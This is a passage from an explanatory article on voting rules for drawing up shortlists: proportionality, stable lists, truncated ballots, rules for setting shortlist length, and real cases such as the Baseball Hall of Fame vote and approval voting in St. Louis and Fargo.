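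Caiata and colleagues conclude that rules designed to find individually popular options do surprisingly well on tests of proportionality. But many of those tests apply only when a large group agrees closely, which seldom happens in an electorate with little structure. *Allocation Proportionality of OWA-Based Committee Scoring Rules* (2026) measures how closely each party's share of places matches its share of support. By that measure, Borda was usually the least proportional rule and favoured the larger parties. Giving each voter W votes had the same bias to a smaller degree. This finding is more relevant for a pool with recognisable factions.

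### Why institutions use rules that miss stable lists

Barberà and Coelho (2008), in *How to choose a non-controversial list with k names*, examine six voting rules that institutions use to draw up a list from which someone else makes an appointment. When voters are sincere, each of the six sometimes fails to choose a majority-stable list when one exists. The same is true of every rule that gives fixed points for each rank, including the Borda count and every exact-v ballot.

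These rules can fail, but that does not mean they often do. *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* (2023) reports that only 18 of the 1,079 Scottish elections lacked a majority-stable list with the right number of candidates, so institutions cannot excuse the failures by arguing that such lists seldom exist.

Barberà and Coelho offer a better explanation for why such rules survive. Aziz and colleagues describe one of Barberà and Coelho's results, that stability can conflict with the natural demand that a longer list keep everyone on the shorter one. For example, suppose a and b tie with every other option and with each other, while c beats d, d beats e, and e beats c. The only majority-stable list of two is a and b. Adding any third option makes the list unstable, because that option loses to one of the two left out. The only majority-stable list of three is c,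 d and e. An institution that announced two names and then decided to add a third would have to replace both to keep the list stable.

This conflict arises only when some comparisons are tied. Without ties, there is at most one majority-stable list of each length, Copeland's method finds it if it exists, and each longer stable list contains all the shorter ones. Aziz and colleagues therefore see no fundamental obstacle to a rule that finds stable lists and never drops a name as the list grows, provided that stability requires each listed option to beat, not just tie, every unlisted one.

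Strategic voting may also make the failures less serious, since Barberà and Coelho's negative result for the six rules covers only sincere voters. Suppose each voter must mark exactly W options, and the list includes x even though a majority prefers y, which was left off. If voters value each option separately, that majority would like to replace x with y and keep the rest of the list, and it has enough votes to do so if all its members mark the new list. A list that no group can improve by coordinating must therefore be majority-stable. Judges on a court who discuss candidates for weeks may be able to coordinate in this way, but people who send in nominations separately cannot.

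### Incomplete rankings and exhausted ballots

The counts so far assume that everyone ranks all six options, but many voters rank fewer. *Proportionality in Practice* (2025) examines about 5.5 million ballots from 1,070 multi-seat Scottish council elections. About 14% of voters ranked only one candidate, and 58% ranked fewer candidates than there were seats.

A ballot is *exhausted* when every option ranked on it has been eliminated or has already won a place, so the vote can't transfer to another option. To see how exhausted ballots can affect the result, suppose the voters in the worked example hold the same opinions but rank only the options they approve.

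| Count | All six ranked | Only approved options ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | A1, B1, B2 | A1, B1, B2 |
| STV | A1, A2, B1 | A1, B1, B2 |
| Borda, no points for blanks | A1, B1, C | A1, B1, C |
| Borda, blanks share the next rank | A1, B1, C | A1, A2, B1 |
| Most majority wins | A1, A2, C | A1, A2, B1 |

Under STV, the eight voters who rank C and then A1 have no remaining candidates on their ballots when C is eliminated. Their votes used to pass to A2, which now stays at 17 and loses the last place to B2, which has 21. In the majority count, C used to beat A1 by 57 to 43. The 21 voters who rank only B2 and B1 no longer count in that comparison, so C loses to A1 by 43 to 36, and it falls from first place to fourth overall.

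Counting the same ballots as approvals, ignoring the order, would put C first with 52 marks. Asking for an order gave the organiser more information, yet two counting methods that shortlisted C when everyone ranked all six options leave it out with these shorter rankings. A method's record with complete rankings may therefore not carry over to short ones.

Short rankings also weaken STV's guarantee of representation for groups. The guarantee covers only groups of voters who rank the same set of options on top, and few such groups on real ballots are large enough to qualify. In one Scottish election with 35 possible sets of winners, *Proportionality in Practice* finds that all 35 would have satisfied the guarantee, but only 12 were locally stable.

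Graham-Squire, Jones and McCune (2024), in *New fairness criteria for truncated ballots in multi-winner ranked-choice elections*, propose another test. Removing ballots that rank only losing candidates should not change who wins. STV can fail this test. It does better on the paper's criteria than one method that gradually counts lower ranks as approvals, but worse than the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which chooses the list that scores highest when each voter is represented by their favourite candidate on it.

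The Borda count needs a rule for blanks. The table shows that this rule can decide who is shortlisted, and it also affects how people vote. *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (Lieberman and Jones, 2026) gives an example with five voters, five candidates and two places. One voter ranks a, b and c in that order. If blanks earn no points, b and c win with 13 and 12 points, and a loses with 11. By leaving c off the ballot, this voter lowers c's score by two points and gets a elected instead.

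If blanks share the next available rank, that trick fails because c still receives two points. The voter instead has a reason to falsely rank two unwanted candidates above c, a tactic called *burying*. Burying may do more harm than the incomplete rankings that the first treatment encourages, since it adds support for options that nobody involved wants.

STV is more robust here because it uses a later choice only after the earlier ones have been elected or eliminated, so naming a second choice cannot hurt the first. Approval voters lack this protection, which is why the 28 voters might drop C to save B1. Lieberman and Jones find STV relatively resistant to strategy overall, though under every rule they studied, a voter can sometimes gain by not ranking a favourite first.

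### Is the ranking worth the effort?

Ranking every option quickly becomes more work as the pool grows, so most shortlisting ballots could ask voters to rank only a few favourites. The number of pairs a ballot separates gives a rough measure of how much the organiser learns from this ranking. Marking r of m options separates r(m - r) pairs, as before, and ranking the marked options separates another r(r - 1)/2.

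| Options in the pool | Favourites named | Pairs separated by marks | Pairs added by ranking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 45 |
| 70 | 10 | 600 | 45 |
| 200 | 10 | 1,900 | 45 |

In the pool of 200, ordering ten favourites adds only about 2% to the number of pairs a ballot compares. These pairs may be more valuable than most, since they concern options that at least one person likes. But for a shortlist, the order of two options matters only if one makes the list and the other does not. Order matters much more in the final round, when the group has to pick one option.

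Elimination has a further problem in large pools, where most candidates may get no first choices. If 12 jurors rank 200 books, at least 188 books get none. Instant runoff eliminates all of these, even a book that all 12 jurors rank second, before counting any second choices. STV does the same unless a winning book has surplus votes to transfer, which is impossible if the jurors have 12 different favourites. In an approval vote, the book that everyone ranked second would get 12 votes if all the jurors approved it.

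Such a book would get credit under Borda or majority comparisons, but both methods rely on voters ranking far enough down the list. That is reasonable for a small pool, but with a large one the organiser would be asking people to order dozens of options they barely know, and would then treat those guesses as seriously as the considered choices at the top.

The experience of Raftery and colleagues fits this division. They report that university departments have used STV to choose which job candidates to interview, and that those involved were generally satisfied. One member of the group has also seen approval voting work well with many candidates, little information about each, and no parties or slates. His example is early in hiring, when a department cuts a long list to a few finalists. This is only the judgement of experienced users, without a controlled comparison, but the arithmetic above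 supports it.

Their software also offers a compromise, a form of STV in which voters can give several options the same rank. If two options share first place on a ballot, each gets half a vote, and if one is eliminated, the other gets the whole vote. Voters can then rank the options they have compared and leave the rest tied. A voter can also put every approved option in first place and rank nothing else, which takes no more work than an approval ballot.

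If all 100 voters in the worked example do this, A3 is eliminated first and B2 second. B1 then has 35 votes and wins a spot. Part of its surplus goes to C, which reaches the quota with 26.9 votes, and A1 takes the final spot on the shortlist. C makes the shortlist because the voters who approve both B1 and C no longer have to rank one below the other.

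## How long should the shortlist be?

Every counting method described so far produces a shortlist of fixed length, which can separate options with nearly equal scores. In the worked example under unlimited approval, a list of two would leave out B1, which is only two votes behind A1. Lackner and Maly estimate that if 100 voters are each as likely to approve one option as another, chance alone will make the two scores differ by at least five votes about half the time, and by at least 12 votes about one time in ten. Even B1's six-vote lead over A2, which decides third place, is therefore weak evidence that B1 is better.

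Few organisers have a strong reason to want five finalists rather than six, and there is no accepted formula for the right number. Lackner and Maly mention an argument by the economist J. Atsu Amegashie that the best length grows with the square root of the pool, so a pool four times as large should have a shortlist twice as long. Organisers can instead let the votes decide how many options make the list, as well as which ones.

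### Four conditions

Lackner and Maly require four things of any rule for shortlisting.

- *Anonymity.* It makes no difference who cast which ballot.
- *Neutrality.* The rule treats all options alike.
- *Efficiency.* No option on the list has a lower score than an option left off it.
- *Non-tiebreaking.* Options with equal scores are either all on the list or all off it.

No rule with a fixed number of places can always meet the fourth condition. Rules that meet all four conditions differ only in how far down the scores the shortlist extends.

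Efficiency is the condition that rules out proportional representation. Suppose 60 voters approve a, b and c, and the other 40 approve only d. A proportional list of three, such as a, b and d, is not efficient because it leaves out c, which has 60 approvals, and includes d, which has 40. A flexible length helps a little, since the organiser can add d as a fourth option. But a list that includes d must also include everything the majority approves, so if the majority approves 20 options, the list must have at least 21.

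### Where to cut

Lackner and Maly illustrate the possible rules with ten voters and eight options, which score 10, 10, 9, 8, 6, 3, 3 and 0. A fixed length of three works for these scores, but a length of one or six would need a tie-break. The table shows how many options each rule shortlists for these scores and for the worked example (52, 51, 49, 43, 27 and 21).

| Rule | Last option on the list | Ten voters | Worked example |
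|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length, extended for ties | The third, plus any that tie with it | 3 | 3 |
| Percentage threshold | The last with marks from over half the voters | 5 | 2 |
| Relative threshold | The last with over half the top score | 5 | 5 |
| First Majority | The one that brings the list's total above half of all marks | 3 | 3 |
| Next-2 | The first with more marks than the next two combined | 7 | 5 |
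| First k-Gap | The first that leads the next by at least k votes | 4 | 4 |
| Largest Gap | The one just above the biggest drop | 5 | 4 |

For First k-Gap, k is 2 with ten voters and 12 with 100. The two thresholds give the same result for the ten voters because everybody approves of the top options. First Majority stops at three options because the first three have 29 of the eight options' 49 marks, which is more than half. The biggest drop is three votes, both from 6 to 3 and from 3 to 0, and the rule that cuts at the biggest drop uses the higher one.

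Most of these rules keep tied options together but can still separate nearly tied ones. In the worked example, the percentage threshold lists A1 with 51 marks and omits B1 with 49. First k-Gap is the exception, since it never separates two options whose scores differ by less than k. Lackner and Maly prove that First k-Gap gives the shortest lists of any rule that has this property, satisfies efficiency and always lists something.

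The drawback of this protection is that an option can lose its place even though its own support hasn't changed. If the third of the eight options drops from 9 votes to 8, the first gap of two votes is now above it, and the list shrinks from four options to two, so the fourth option is dropped along with the third.

The scores may also fall in such small steps that there is no gap of k votes anywhere, in which case the rule lists the whole pool. Lackner and Maly show that a rule can only guarantee to keep close scores together, include any option that everyone approves and exclude any that nobody approves if

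n > (k - 1)(m - 1)

With 30 options and k = 5, that takes 117 voters. With 200 options, even k = 2 takes 200 voters, so a jury of 12 cannot have all three guarantees.

Kilgour objects to thresholds and ballot limits as "essentially arbitrary" and looks for rules that derive the length from the votes. One of his proposals scores a list by its total approvals minus its total blanks. In the worked example, C contributes 52 - 48 = 4 and A1 contributes 2, but B1 would subtract 2, so the best list is C and A1. This is the same as a threshold of half the voters, though it may look less arbitrary. It counts each blank as a vote against, which is hard to defend when voters have not looked at most of the pool.

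Next-2 and First Majority need no percentage, but they can be erratic. In one of Kilgour's examples, five options have 40, 20, 19, 12 and 9 marks. Next-2 lists only the first, because 40 is more than 20 + 19. If the second option gets one more mark, the next two add up to 40 as well, and the list grows to four options. If the rule compares each option with the next three combined instead of the next two, it lists four even without the extra mark. Choosing between two and three seems no less arbitrary than choosing a percentage.

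### Copies and hopeless entries

An earlier section showed that a copy of C takes B1's place when the shortlist has a fixed length, but the list can grow to make room for the copy when the votes set the length. In the worked example, First k-Gap with k = 5 lists C, A1 and B1, and if someone enters a copy of C, the copy joins them. Both kinds of threshold and Largest Gap also withstand copies in this way, but First Majority and Next-2 do not. For example, if three options have 3, 2 and 0 marks, First Majority lists only the first, but if someone enters a copy of the second, the second and its copy are both listed too.

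Removing an option that failed to make the list should not change the result either. Thresholds, First k-Gap and a fixed length extended for ties meet this test, but First Majority, Next-2 and Largest Gap fail it. In the worked example, First Majority lists C, A1 and B1. If A3 and B2 had never entered, the total would fall from 243 marks to 195, C and A1 alone would have more than half, and B1 would lose its place. Weak entries that attract a few votes can therefore lengthen the list under First Majority, which is awkward for an open call.

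Only the two thresholds and First k-Gap withstand both changes, apart from a rule that lists nothing but the top scorers.

### Simulated voters

Lackner and Maly tested these rules on simulated elections with 100 voters and 30 options. Each option had a quality between 0 and 1, which was also the probability that a voter would approve it. They drew the qualities from a bell curve centred on 0.75 and cut off at 0 and 1, so that several options were strong. They measured how long each rule's lists were and how often those lists included the best option.

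In the noise experiment, voters gradually lost the ability to tell options apart. At noise level λ, the chance of approving an option of quality q was

(1 - λ)q + 0.5λ

so at λ = 1 every option had an even chance. In the bias experiment, some voters were only half as likely as they should have been to approve certain options. About half the options suffered from this, always including the best one. Lackner and Maly ran 1,000 elections at each level of noise and bias.

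A list of only the top scorers usually had about one option and often missed the best option when there was a lot of noise. Listing four options, plus any ties, was far more reliable. The 50% threshold kept the best option on the list until λ reached about 0.8, but only by producing very long lists.

First 5-Gap was the only rule whose lists grew substantially as noise increased. Noise pulls the scores together, so gaps of five votes become rarer and the rule goes further down the ranking before it stops. This is sensible because a group should eliminate fewer candidates when it knows less about them. The 50% threshold and Largest Gap did the opposite, producing long lists when voters were accurate and shorter ones when they were not.

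None of the rules lengthened the list in response to bias. Bias lowers the scores of good options without closing the gaps between scores, so the totals don't reveal it. Fixed-length lists did best under bias because an option that unfairly loses some votes can still come fourth or fifth.

With these settings and no noise, the average simulated voter approves about 21 of the 30 options, whereas someone choosing from 200 books may mark five. Such high approval rates gave the 50% threshold an advantage that it would not have in most large pools.

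### The Hugo shortlists

The second test used real nominations for the Hugo Awards from 2018 to 2021, 78 shortlists in all. By then E Pluribus Hugo was choosing six finalists per category. Lackner and Maly asked which rules would have shortlisted the eventual winner.

The eventual winner was always among the seven works with the most nominations, and in three cases it was seventh.

| Rule | Average length | Winners included |
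|---|---|---|
| Top six, plus ties | 6.09 | 98.7% |
| Top six, or fewer if there is a large gap | 5.96 | 98.7% |
| Top seven, plus ties | 7.21 | 100% |
| Top seven, or fewer if there is a large gap | 7.05 | 100% |

The rules that cut at a large gap are versions of what Lackner and Maly call Top-s-First-k-Gap. The organiser sets a preferred maximum length s and a gap of k votes, where k is about 30% of the number of voters. If the first gap of that size comes within the top s options, the shortlist ends there. Otherwise, it includes the top s options plus any ties.

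Over all 78 shortlists, the rule removes only 12 of the 562 places without losing a winner, and Lackner and Maly found the best value of k by testing many values on the same data. For an award like this one, a plain list of six or seven does nearly as well and is easier to explain.

The figure of seven is also weaker evidence about the ideal length than it seems. Only finalists could win, so we can't tell whether a work in tenth place would have won if it had been on the ballot. But the nominators' favourite often didn't win the final vote, which is a good reason to shortlist more than one or two works.

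Relative thresholds balanced length and reliability well in the Hugo data, and percentage thresholds did worse. The top work's share of the vote varied greatly between categories, so a percentage that suited one category was too high or too low for another. Rules based on approvals minus blanks mostly returned an empty list, because few works had nominations from half the voters.

Lackner and Maly finally recommend three rules for different purposes:

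- A fixed length, extended for ties, when the number of finalists matters or when the organiser suspects that voters are inaccurate or biased.
- Top-s-First-k-Gap, when voters are likely to judge well.
- A percentage threshold, when each option should succeed or fail on its own merits.

Lackner and Maly recommended First k-Gap without a maximum in an earlier version of the paper, but it often produced lists longer than necessary. The case for the percentage threshold is based on a theorem that, of all the rules that meet the four conditions, only thresholds make whether an option is shortlisted depend solely on who approved it. Voters then have no reason to leave an option they approve of blank to help another, because the two are not competing for a place.

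### How a cap moves the bar

Limiting each person's votes undermines this advantage. It also lowers the scores, which matters more under a threshold than under a fixed length. If every score fell by half, the top three would stay the same, but options that used to clear a 50% threshold might all miss it. The table applies two thresholds to the four ballots from the worked example.

| Ballot | Over half the voters | Over half the top score |
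|---|---|---|
| One vote | nobody | B1, A1, B2, A2 |
| Two votes | A1 | A1, B1, A2, C |
| Unlimited approval | C, A1 | C, A1, B1, A2, A3 |
| Exactly three votes | C, A1, A2 | C, A1, A2, B1, B2 |

The voters' opinions are the same in every row, but the percentage bar produces shortlists of anywhere from zero to three options. The relative threshold falls when the cap lowers the top score, so its shortlists vary less in length, though not less in content.

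An organiser can use a simple calculation to spot a bar that is too high. The options' approval percentages add up to 100% times the average ballot size. If voters have five votes each and there are 200 options, the average option can have at most 2.5% approval. If each voter has v votes and the bar is a share t of the voters, no more than v/t options can reach it, and they reach that number only if voters agree almost completely. With five votes and a 50% bar, the maximum is ten options, but scattered votes could easily leave none.

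How many candidates voters mark affects the length of the shortlist, even without a cap. In the two sets of sincere ballots discussed earlier, a 50% threshold shortlists nobody when A's supporters mark generously, and only C when B's supporters do.

### The Baseball Hall of Fame

The annual vote for the National Baseball Hall of Fame is a well-known election that combines a high bar with a cap. Members of the Baseball Writers' Association of America (BBWAA) may each mark up to ten retired players. Jaffe, in *The Big Questions About the 2026 BBWAA Hall of Fame Ballot*, explains that a player needs marks on 75% of the ballots, without rounding up. Players below 5% leave the ballot, and those who get at least 5% but miss the 75% bar may return for up to ten years in total. The election has no second round, but it works like a shortlist whose length depends on how many players reach 75%.

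The Baseball Hall of Fame's *Carlos Beltrán, Andruw Jones Elected to Hall of Fame by BBWAA* reports the latest result, from January 2026. There were 27 candidates, and election required votes on 319 of the 425 ballots. Carlos Beltrán got 358 votes (84.2%) and Andruw Jones 333 (78.4%). Chase Utley was third with 251 (59.1%), and Andy Pettitte fourth with 206. The average ballot had 5.77 names, down from 6.77 the year before, and 20.9% of voters used all ten votes.

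Voters cast enough marks to put seven players over the bar, but elected only two, Beltrán and Jones. Largest Gap selects the same two, and a 50% bar adds Utley. First Majority and a threshold of half the top score each list five players, while Next-2 lists 16. Next-2 would hardly suit an honour that is meant to be rare, so the Hall has to choose a standard from outside the votes, even though Kilgour finds such a standard arbitrary.

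Eleven voters returned blank ballots. A blank ballot doesn't affect which options have the most marks, but under a percentage bar it raises the number of votes every option needs. Without those 11 ballots, a player would have needed 311 votes for election instead of 319. No player received from 311 to 318 votes, so the blank ballots didn't change the result.

The cap probably changed nothing in 2026 either. It could have affected only the voters who used all ten votes, and there were about 89 of them. Pettitte was 113 votes short, so he and everyone below him would have missed even with all 89. Utley was 68 short, so he would have needed most of the 89 to have left him out only for lack of space.

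A decade earlier, the cap was a constraint. Fox Sports' *Baseball Hall of Fame nixes request to increase ballot size* reports averages of 8.39 and 8.42 names per ballot in two successive elections, both records at the time, with over half the voters using all ten votes. The BBWAA proposed a limit of 12. According to theScore's *HOF committee to consider allowing BBWAA to vote up to 12 candidates*, the Hall had already indicated that it would not accept an unlimited number. In 2015 it rejected 12 as well. Fox Sports reports that the Hall wanted election to be difficult, to keep the Hall exclusive, and that its board was comfortable with ten.

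That argument confuses the cap on votes with the threshold for election. The 75% threshold already makes election difficult, and the Hall could raise it if too many players got in. The cap prevents voters who have chosen ten players from reporting what they think of an eleventh. It also makes candidates compete for space on a ballot, although Lackner and Maly cite this election as one where a player's success should not depend on who else is eligible.

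On the other hand, NBC Sports' *BBWAA votes to recommend Hall of Fame ballot increases* doubted at the time that raising the limit from 10 to 12 would make much difference. The numbers partly support this. If half the voters were at the limit, two more votes each would have added at most about one name to the average ballot. That could still matter to a player just below 75% or 5%.

A tight cap on votes seems most dangerous at the lower bar, the share a candidate needs to stay on the ballot. A voter with 12 favourites has good reason to drop newcomers who can't win yet, and if enough voters do so, those newcomers won't be back the next year. Jones, who got in during his ninth year on the ballot, had only 7.5% in 2019. Félix Hernández rose from 20.6% to 46.1% in one year. In *The Envelope Please*, Jaffe writes that he had voted for Hernández in 2025 mainly to keep him on the ballot. Most shortlists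 don't give candidates another chance the next year, so setting the bar too high does more damage in those cases.

Removing the cap would not necessarily elect many more players. Longer ballots raise the average score, but a player clears a high bar only if enough voters agree on him. Readers of FanGraphs, a baseball statistics site, vote each year under the same cap and bar, and Jaffe compares their choices with the writers'. In 2024 and 2025 the readers marked about one more name per ballot than the writers, yet they put two players over 75% each year while the writers put three.

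Writers also differ in how many players they think deserve election. Cooperstown Cred's *2026 virtual ballot* reports that of the first 234 voters to reveal their choices, 65 marked ten names, 57 marked seven to nine, five marked one and four marked none. When players need a set percentage of the vote to be elected, a change in the mix of voters who favor many players ("Big Hall") and few ("Small Hall") can change who gets in, even if nobody changes their mind about any player.

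The Baseball Hall of Fame's *2027 BBWAA Hall of Fame Ballot Announced* (November 2026) again lists 27 candidates and keeps the 75% bar. FanGraphs' *The Big Questions About the 2027 BBWAA Hall of Fame Ballot* (2026) calls it the "weakest ballot in recent memory". If the voters agree, few will need all ten votes, and the cap will again matter much less than the bar.

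## What have trials and real elections shown?

Public elections that narrow a field usually fix the length of the shortlist in advance, often at two. St. Louis, Missouri, has now used unlimited approval voting twice to choose its two finalists for mayor. These elections are the most direct public evidence of how people use that ballot to shortlist candidates. But they show only what voters did under one rule, and much of the commentary comes from people who campaign for that rule.

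### Two finalists in St. Louis

Before St. Louis adopted approval voting, candidates could win a mayoral primary with less than 33% of the vote. In *St. Louis Voters Use New Approval Voting System in March Primary Election*, the Center for Election Science, which promotes approval voting, blames vote splitting along ideological and racial lines. In 2020, 68% of voters backed the new system. MCI Maps' *"Approval Voting" in the St. Louis Mayoral Election* reports that many heavily Black wards narrowly opposed the measure, while whiter wards favoured it.

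Four candidates ran for mayor in St. Louis's first approval primary, in March 2021. Electowiki's *2021 St. Louis mayoral election* reports that, on 44,571 ballots, Tishaura Jones received 25,388 approvals (57.0%), Cara Spencer 20,659 (46.4%), Lewis Reed 17,186 (38.6%) and Andrew Jones 6,428 (14.4%). Tishaura Jones then beat Spencer in the final by 52% to 48%, according to Ballotpedia's *St. Louis holds municipal general election* (2021).

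The average 2021 ballot had 1.56 marks. The totals give only a range for how many people marked a single name. There were 25,090 more marks than ballots. If everyone who marked several names marked exactly two, they made up 56% of voters, and if they all marked three, 28%. So between 44% and 72% marked a single name, assuming that nobody marked all four or none. An observer quoted by the Riverfront Times (2021) on election night guessed from partial results that about 40% had marked more than one.

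approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025) analyses 34,945 individual ballots from March 2025. It finds that voters marked 1.4 names on average, with 67.2% marking one, 26.1% two, 6.3% three and 0.4% all four. The table combines these figures with the certified totals in Ballotpedia's *Mayoral election in St. Louis, Missouri (2025)*.

| Candidate | Marks | Share of ballots | Supporters who marked nobody else |
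|---|---|---|---|
| Cara Spencer | **23,826** | 68.1% | 61.2% |
| Tishaura Jones | **11,612** | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| Michael Butler | 8,701 | 24.9% | 15.6% |
| Andrew Jones | 4,769 | 13.6% | 16.9% |

Spencer went on to win the final.

The last column could reflect tactical voting. Someone whose favourite is likely to reach the final has little reason to help a rival, while someone who likes an outsider has good reason to add a stronger candidate. But the same pattern would appear without tactics if Butler and Andrew Jones got most of their marks as people's second choices. Some voters may also not have known they could mark several names, as the observer in 2021 suspected. It isn't possible to tell from the ballots which of these explanations apply.

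The shortlist represented most voters. About 3,120 people marked both finalists, so only about 7.5% of voters had marked neither. Any other pair would have left out more voters; Spencer and Butler, for instance, would have left out 22%. Here the two candidates with the most marks were also the pair that covered the most voters, which unlimited approval does not guarantee.

If voters had been limited to one vote, Spencer and Tishaura Jones would almost certainly still have advanced, provided the same people had turned out and each had voted for someone they marked. According to Electorama, 14,588 ballots marked only Spencer, more than the total number of marks for any other candidate. Jones was the only candidate marked on 6,730 ballots, and Butler on about 1,360. Even if Jones had lost every voter who also marked another candidate, Butler would have needed the votes of at least 73% of the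 people who marked him and someone else to overtake her. The totals for 2021, when Reed was less than eight points behind Spencer, are too coarse for this test.

Winning percentages from before and after the switch to approval voting measure different things. Advocates prefer to compare the old winning shares of about 32% with the new ones of 57% and 68%, which makes approval voting look better because a second mark can only raise a candidate's percentage. As a share of all marks, Jones's 57% in 2021 was 36%, and Spencer's 68% in 2025 was 49%. Those lower figures understate the candidates' support, since a second mark does express real support.

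The more useful finding for an organiser is that voters marked few candidates. Under the theory described earlier, a voter who knows nothing about the other votes would mark half the candidates on average, or two out of four. Voters in St. Louis marked fewer, and they did not necessarily mark more when there were more candidates. In a 2021 ward race with six candidates, approval.vote's *St Louis, MO Alderman* (2021) reports an average of 1.4. The average over the 38 races on the site is 1.3.

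### Fargo's three elections

Fargo, North Dakota, used approval voting in 2020, 2022 and 2024. The city elected people without a second round, so its elections provide more evidence about approval ballots than about shortlisting. MPR News' *Lawmakers scrapped Fargo’s novel voting system* (2026) reports that two city commissioners had won in 2016 with 15% and 16% of the vote, and that more than 63% of voters supported the change to approval voting in 2018.

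Timothy Mahoney won Fargo's 2022 mayoral race with marks from 64.6% of voters, and approval.vote's *Fargo, ND Mayor* (2022) reports an average of 1.6 marks per ballot. In 2024, when voters filled two commission seats, the average was 2.2, and approval.vote's *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2024) lists the winners at 46.3% and 44.5%. Both races had eight candidates by the site's count. The higher average in 2024 fits the laboratory finding that people tend to mark more options when there are more places to fill, though voters may also have marked fewer candidates in 2022 because the incumbent was popular.

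North Dakota legislators ended Fargo's use of approval voting at their second attempt. In 2023 Governor Doug Burgum vetoed a ban, and the House overrode the veto but the Senate did not, according to iNFOnews.ca's *North Dakota governor signs bill doing away with Fargo’s unusual voting system*. The next ban passed the House by 75 votes to 16 and the Senate by 38 to 8. Governor Kelly Armstrong signed it on April 16, 2025, according to Reform Fargo, the group behind the city's original change. The law, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1297* (2025), forbids approval voting and ranked-choice voting in any election "to elect or nominate" a candidate for public office, so a primary like the one in St. Louis would also be illegal in North Dakota.

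Armstrong told KFGO, a local radio station, that the state needs a consistent and efficient voting method. Ben Koppelman, who sponsored both bills, objected to approval voting itself, telling MPR News that it elects candidates who "pander to the middle" and hide their real beliefs. Supporters praise approval voting for much the same property, which they describe as finding candidates with broad support. Mahoney said that the people of Fargo liked the system.

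In June 2026 Fargo voted again under its old rules, which gave each voter a single vote for mayor. Andrew Eggers, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told MPR News before the election that having five candidates was already a failure, because the field should be narrowed before a single-vote election. Even so, Josh Boschee finished well ahead with 46.7%, more than any two of his rivals combined, according to *North Dakota Election Results*, which reproduces the official figures.

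The winners of the two commission seats in 2026 got 17.6% and 17.2%, down from 46.3% and 44.5% in 2024. Most of the drop comes from a change of denominator. The 2026 percentages are shares of votes, and people could vote for more than one commissioner. As shares of votes, the 2024 winners had 21% and 20%. As shares of the 21,627 people who voted for mayor, the 2026 winners had about 31% and 30%. Support was lower in 2026 on either basis, but the candidates were also different. The 15% and 16% from 2016 also seem to be shares of votes, so comparing them with the 46% from 2024 exaggerates what approval voting achieved.

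### One vote and 61 candidates

California puts all candidates for governor in one primary, whatever their party. Each voter has one vote, and the top two candidates go on to the general election. In June 2026, 61 people ran: 24 Democrats, 12 Republicans, two from smaller parties and 23 with no party preference (Ballotpedia, 2026). The certified results come from the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Election Results*.

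| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Xavier Becerra (Democrat) | **2,590,958** | 28.1% |
| Steve Hilton (Republican) | **2,276,271** | 24.7% |
| Tom Steyer (Democrat) | 2,109,984 | 22.9% |
| Chad Bianco (Republican) | 941,323 | 10.2% |
| Katie Porter (Democrat) | 403,822 | 4.4% |
| Matt Mahan (Democrat) | 327,477 | 3.5% |
| 55 others | 584,123 | 6.3% |

About 47% of voters had backed a candidate who did not reach the final. In the primary for lieutenant governor, the figure was 63%, because the top two candidates received only 19.1% and 17.8% of the vote.

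Second place for governor depended on how each party's votes happened to divide among its candidates. Steyer would have passed Hilton if 23% of Porter's and Mahan's supporters had voted for him instead. If Hilton and Bianco had split their combined vote evenly, each would have had about 17%, and two Democrats would have reached the final. The Washington Examiner's *Becerra advances in California gubernatorial primary* (2026) reports that Democrats had worried for weeks about their fractured field.

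The group California Approves responded with an initiative, the Approval Voting for Primary Elections Act. It would let voters mark every candidate they approve of in primaries for state and congressional office, and the top two would still advance. The initiative is an ordinary statute, not a constitutional amendment, and would not change regular general elections or presidential primaries (Winger, 2026, *California Initiative for Approval Voting*). The California Secretary of State lists an official summary dated November 17, 2026. Supporters have until May 17, 2027 to collect 546,651 signatures, and they hope to reach the ballot in November 2028.

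A rival measure could make theirs irrelevant. The California Attorney General's *Initiative 26-0004* (2026) summarises a constitutional amendment that would repeal the top-two primary. Gotta's *Effort to repeal California’s top-two 'jungle' primary system is closer to qualifying* (2026) reports that its backers want to return to party primaries and are also aiming for 2028. CalMatters' *Independent voters can be heard in California* (2026), a guest commentary, defends the present system and argues that one unpredictable race is a poor reason to scrap it, but leaves open how many names a voter should be able to mark.

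The California Approves campaign argues in *Approval Voting Primary Measure Filed with California Attorney General* (2026) that a single vote cannot distinguish a candidate whom voters reject from one whose supporters split their votes, and that it leads people to abandon candidates they like but think unelectable. The campaign adds that approval voting might make more people willing to run and would need no new machines or software, because counties would still just add up marks.

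The point about split votes is sound, and the primary for governor illustrates it well. But the results don't show whether approval voting would have produced a better final. Each ballot carried one name, so Steyer's approval could have been anything from 22.9% upwards.

Unlimited approval is also open to a serious objection, because similar candidates can fill the shortlist together. The four leading Democrats had 59% of the vote between them, and the two leading Republicans had 35%. Suppose that all of Bianco's supporters had also marked Hilton, giving Hilton about 35%. Steyer would still have passed him if a third of the people who voted for Becerra, Porter or Mahan had added Steyer. Becerra would have needed marks from only 22% of those who voted for Steyer, Porter or Mahan. Voters in St. Louis added second names at about that rate. The change could therefore have produced a final between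 two Democrats and left most Republicans without a candidate. That would be a success for anyone who wants the two most widely liked candidates in the final, but a reason to oppose the measure for anyone who wants a choice between parties. The single vote can also produce such a final by accident.

### Alaska's longer list

Alaska kept one vote per voter in its primary and lengthened the shortlist to four candidates. By the formula given earlier, a group that agrees on one candidate can guarantee that candidate a place with more than 20% of the vote, compared with 33% when there are two places.

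In California, a shortlist of four would have added Steyer and Bianco and reduced the share of voters whose candidate missed the final from 47% to 14%. Unlike the estimates for approval voting, this estimate requires no guesses about second choices. But it assumes that people would have voted the same way with a longer shortlist, and some had probably abandoned their favourite to influence who came second.

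With four finalists, votes can split again in the last round, so Alaska uses ranked ballots there. The 2026 final for governor had three competitive Republicans, according to *Where will ranked choice voting be used in the 2026 elections?* (Oberstaedt and Huang, 2026), an article for FairVote, which campaigns for ranked voting. *Initiative Constitutional Amendment*, a page that argues for approval voting in California, reports that an attempt to repeal the system in 2024 failed by only 743 votes. That result is evidence of how popular the system is, but it is little help in judging the quality of its shortlists.

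### The same voters with two ballots

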